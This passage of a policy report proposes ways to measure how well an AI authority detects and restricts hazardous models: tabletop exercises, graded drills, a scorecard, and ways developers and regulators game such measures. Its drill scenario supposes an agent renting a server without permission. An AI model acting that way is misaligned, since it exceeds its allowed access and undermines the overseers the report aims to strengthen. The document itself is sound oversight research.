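Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed an AI crisis in discussions around a table. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, which the research organisation RAND Europe developed with the UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

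The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They couldn't test the model independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. The sessions exposed these weaknesses in detection, reporting and decision-making before a real crisis did. However, they produced lessons without scores, so it's hard to tell whether a government would do better next time.

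CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has held two similar discussions with companies and foreign partners, the first in June 2024 (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The World Internet Conference lists emergency response and cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps in its 24 countries.

An AI authority could grade its drills as the NRC does. An outside body would plant evidence of an emergency in the logs of a test system at an AI company, such as signs that an agent had rented a server without permission. Staff would know the week of the drill but not the day. Graders would record when someone noticed the evidence, when the authority heard about it, when an official decided to act and when the test system stopped. OpenAI's 35-second halt would cover only the time between the official's decision and the stop.

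The drill should continue until the system is running again, since none of the instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 22% with 95% confidence, provided that the drills resembled real emergencies.

### A scorecard for the oversight chain

Some of the figures needed to judge an authority can come from drills, and others from the authority's ordinary work. The scorecard has one or two measures for each step of the oversight chain.

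| Step | Measure | Unit | Data source | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Major releases tested before use | % | Developers' release notices; the authority's test log | A developer, by calling a major release an update; the authority, by counting a token test |
| Detection | Planted flaws found | % | An outside body that plants the flaws | The outside body, by choosing easy flaws; testers, by learning the set |
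| Detection | Sound models wrongly flagged | % | The same outside body | Testers, by finding out which models are sound |
| Reporting | Median time from incident to report | Days | Developers' logs; the authority's records; public databases | A developer, by hiding or misdating an incident |
| Decision | Median time from report to decision, including decisions not to act | Days | The authority's case files | The authority, by opening files late |
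| Restriction | Median time from order to effect | Hours | Outsiders' attempts to use the system | A developer, by leaving some customers or internal copies connected |
| Restriction | Orders later found unjustified | % | Court rulings and independent reviews | The authority, by cancelling weak orders before a review |

The scorecard leaves out staff and budgets, but if an AI authority performs badly, its staffing is one of the first things to examine. Sullivan, Park and colleagues (2015) suggested a similar approach for emergency services near nuclear plants, in which regulators would look at plans and training only if a service couldn't demonstrate adequate performance.

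The share of unjustified orders needs a careful definition, because a precautionary order can be right even if the model turns out to be harmless. If an authority rightly acts on a 2% chance of catastrophe, 98% of such orders will stop harmless models. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence available at the time supported the order. They should also examine a random sample of cases that the authority closed without acting, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by never issuing an order.

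### The AI Office from August to December 2026

The next table applies the scorecard to the AI Office's first four months with enforcement powers. "Unknown" means the official statements and press reports already discussed give no figure, though the Office may have one.

| Measure | Figure | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases tested before use | Unknown | ENISA, a separate EU agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after its release |
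| Planted flaws found | Unknown | – |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | Unknown | – |
| Median time from incident to report | Unknown | OpenAI had made no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, at least 110 days after the event; accounts of the DSEwiki report conflict |
| Median time from report to decision | Unknown | The Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October |
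| Median time from order to effect | Unknown | No restriction or recall had become public by early December |
| Orders later found unjustified | Unknown | The same |

With seven unknowns, outsiders can't tell whether the Office would find and stop a hazardous model in time. The unknowns don't show that it performs badly, since there may have been no model it should have restricted. If the Office has issued no orders, its share of unjustified orders is undefined (zero divided by zero), and reporting it as 0% would imply good judgement that the Office has not yet had to show.

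The Office could fill in some of the table with little work. It should know when each incident report arrived, which models it tested before release and how long its decisions took. With only two or three incidents, readers might be able to identify a company even from a median, so the Office could wait until it had more incidents or ask the companies for permission to publish. The other figures would take more work. Someone would have to build models with planted flaws, and timing an order would require either a drill or a real restriction.

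### Why an average misleads

Suppose two authorities have filled in their scorecards and converted the times into success rates, such as the share of orders that take effect within a day.

| Step | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 70% | 95% |
| Detection | 70% | 95% |
| Reporting | 70% | 95% |
| Decision | 70% | 60% |
| Restriction | 70% | 5% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |
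| **Hazardous systems stopped** | **17%** | **3%** |

A and B have the same average, but A stops more than six times as many hazardous systems because the chances of success at each step multiply. B finds nearly every hazard, but its orders hardly ever work, perhaps because most of the models it deals with have open weights.

Relying on the average would also lead B to spend money in the wrong place. Raising its testing rate from 95% to 100% adds one percentage point to the average but almost nothing to the share of hazards stopped. Raising the success rate of its restrictions from 5% to 10% adds the same one point but doubles the share stopped.

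As with the policy indices, unknown figures are best handled with a range. Here, the low end comes from multiplying the known rates with every unknown rate set to 0%, and the high end from setting them to 100%. If A had not published its restriction rate, the range would be 0% to 24%. For the AI Office it is 0% to 100%, so the public can't use its scorecard to narrow the combined figure. An authority should publish every rate alongside the range so that readers can see which step is weakest.

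### How people game the measures

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. European bank stress tests are a well-documented example. Each bank runs its own models under common rules, so it has some freedom to choose models that produce a better result.

In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 stress tests at 50 banks. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under their old models tended to make the model changes that reduced projected losses most. Under their 2014 models, the banks' projected losses in 2016 would have been higher by an average of 2.8% of their core capital, and by 12% for the 20 banks that benefited most. These 20 banks' share prices rose more after the results came out, but so did the cost of insuring their debt against default. Investors apparently expected lower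 capital requirements, not safer loans. The new models were about as accurate overall as the old ones, so a regulator that checked only their accuracy would have missed the pattern.

Nuclear operators could also prepare for the score instead of the emergency. The NRC worried that a plant might coach one team through "dress rehearsals" and use it in every graded exercise, so it added a measure of the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills, with a threshold of 80%. A plant can still dilute its failures by running more drills. With 12 failures in 100 opportunities it scores 88%, but another 30 without a failure would raise that to about 91%. The NRC accepts this because additional drills give staff more practice, which is a good argument if the new drills are as hard as the old ones. An AI authority could do the same by testing itself on more planted flaws that are easy to find.

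This can happen without dishonesty. A ten-year review of the Fukushima nuclear accident, posted by the International House of Japan (2026), describes operators who made meeting the regulator's requirements their goal and believed that doing so had achieved safety.

Incident measures can be gamed in a simpler way. A developer that wants to look safe can withhold reports, which may also make the authority's reporting lag look shorter. Both then have a reason to ignore an awkward incident. The authority can also shorten its measured decision times by asking for more documents and counting only from the day the last one arrives.

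An authority under pressure to look active might restrict a model that its developer already planned to retire the following week. The decision would be quick because little was at stake, the developer would comply within minutes, and no court would hear a challenge. The order would improve three of the seven measures without making anyone safer. Reviewers could expose such orders by comparing each one with the developer's plans from before the investigation began.

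### Countermeasures and their costs

Random rechecks like those in Gujarat take a lot of staff time for advanced AI models. If a full examination takes 48 staff-weeks, as in the earlier estimate for the AI Office, repeating two a year would occupy more than two people full-time. Rechecking only one of the four risks would take about 12 staff-weeks per model but would miss errors in the other three. The second team must also work without seeing the first team's results.

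As a cheaper check, an AI authority could copy the NRC's practice of withholding its inspectors' findings. After a drill, the authority would write its own list of mistakes, wait for the developer's account and then compare the two. A developer that leaves a serious mistake out of its account of a drill may do the same after a real incident. In May, the NRC (2026) issued rules for rating the seriousness of a failed self-critique and of a weakness that the operator has not corrected.

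Keeping test items secret makes it harder to prepare for the test, but also harder to challenge an unfair result. American bank groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should have opened its stress tests to public comment before using them to set capital requirements. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to disclose more about its models and scenarios. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposals, arguing in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game the test and that it would provide "illusory comfort". American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* reports that he gave the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies whose stress tests became formulaic and missed growing risks.

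Another governor, Waller (2025), supported disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected it to build confidence in the test's fairness and bring in comments that would improve the models. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained of large year-to-year swings and no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The journal belongs to one of the groups that sued, whose members would benefit from lower requirements. Even so, a regulator that can't explain a result will struggle to defend it in court.

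An AI authority could publish its methods and retired test items, keep the current items secret, and let an independent expert inspect them if a developer appeals. It would have to write new items regularly and check that they still measured the intended hazard. Officials make a similar compromise in nuclear exercises by announcing the week but not the exact time or scenario. Fully unannounced exercises are harder to arrange. NRC staff told GAO that a full exercise can involve hundreds of people, including volunteers, and local officials around the country opposed surprise drills.

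Data from outside the authority and the developer are the hardest for either to manipulate. Hospital records could show whether fewer patients were harmed after a restriction, and independent users could check whether a withdrawn model still answered questions. Philippon and colleagues' comparison with real losses is a check of this kind. However, hospital data can arrive long after a decision, and they are of little use unless hospitals record which AI product they used for each patient. The authority would have to fund or require this record-keeping and strictly limit who could see the records.
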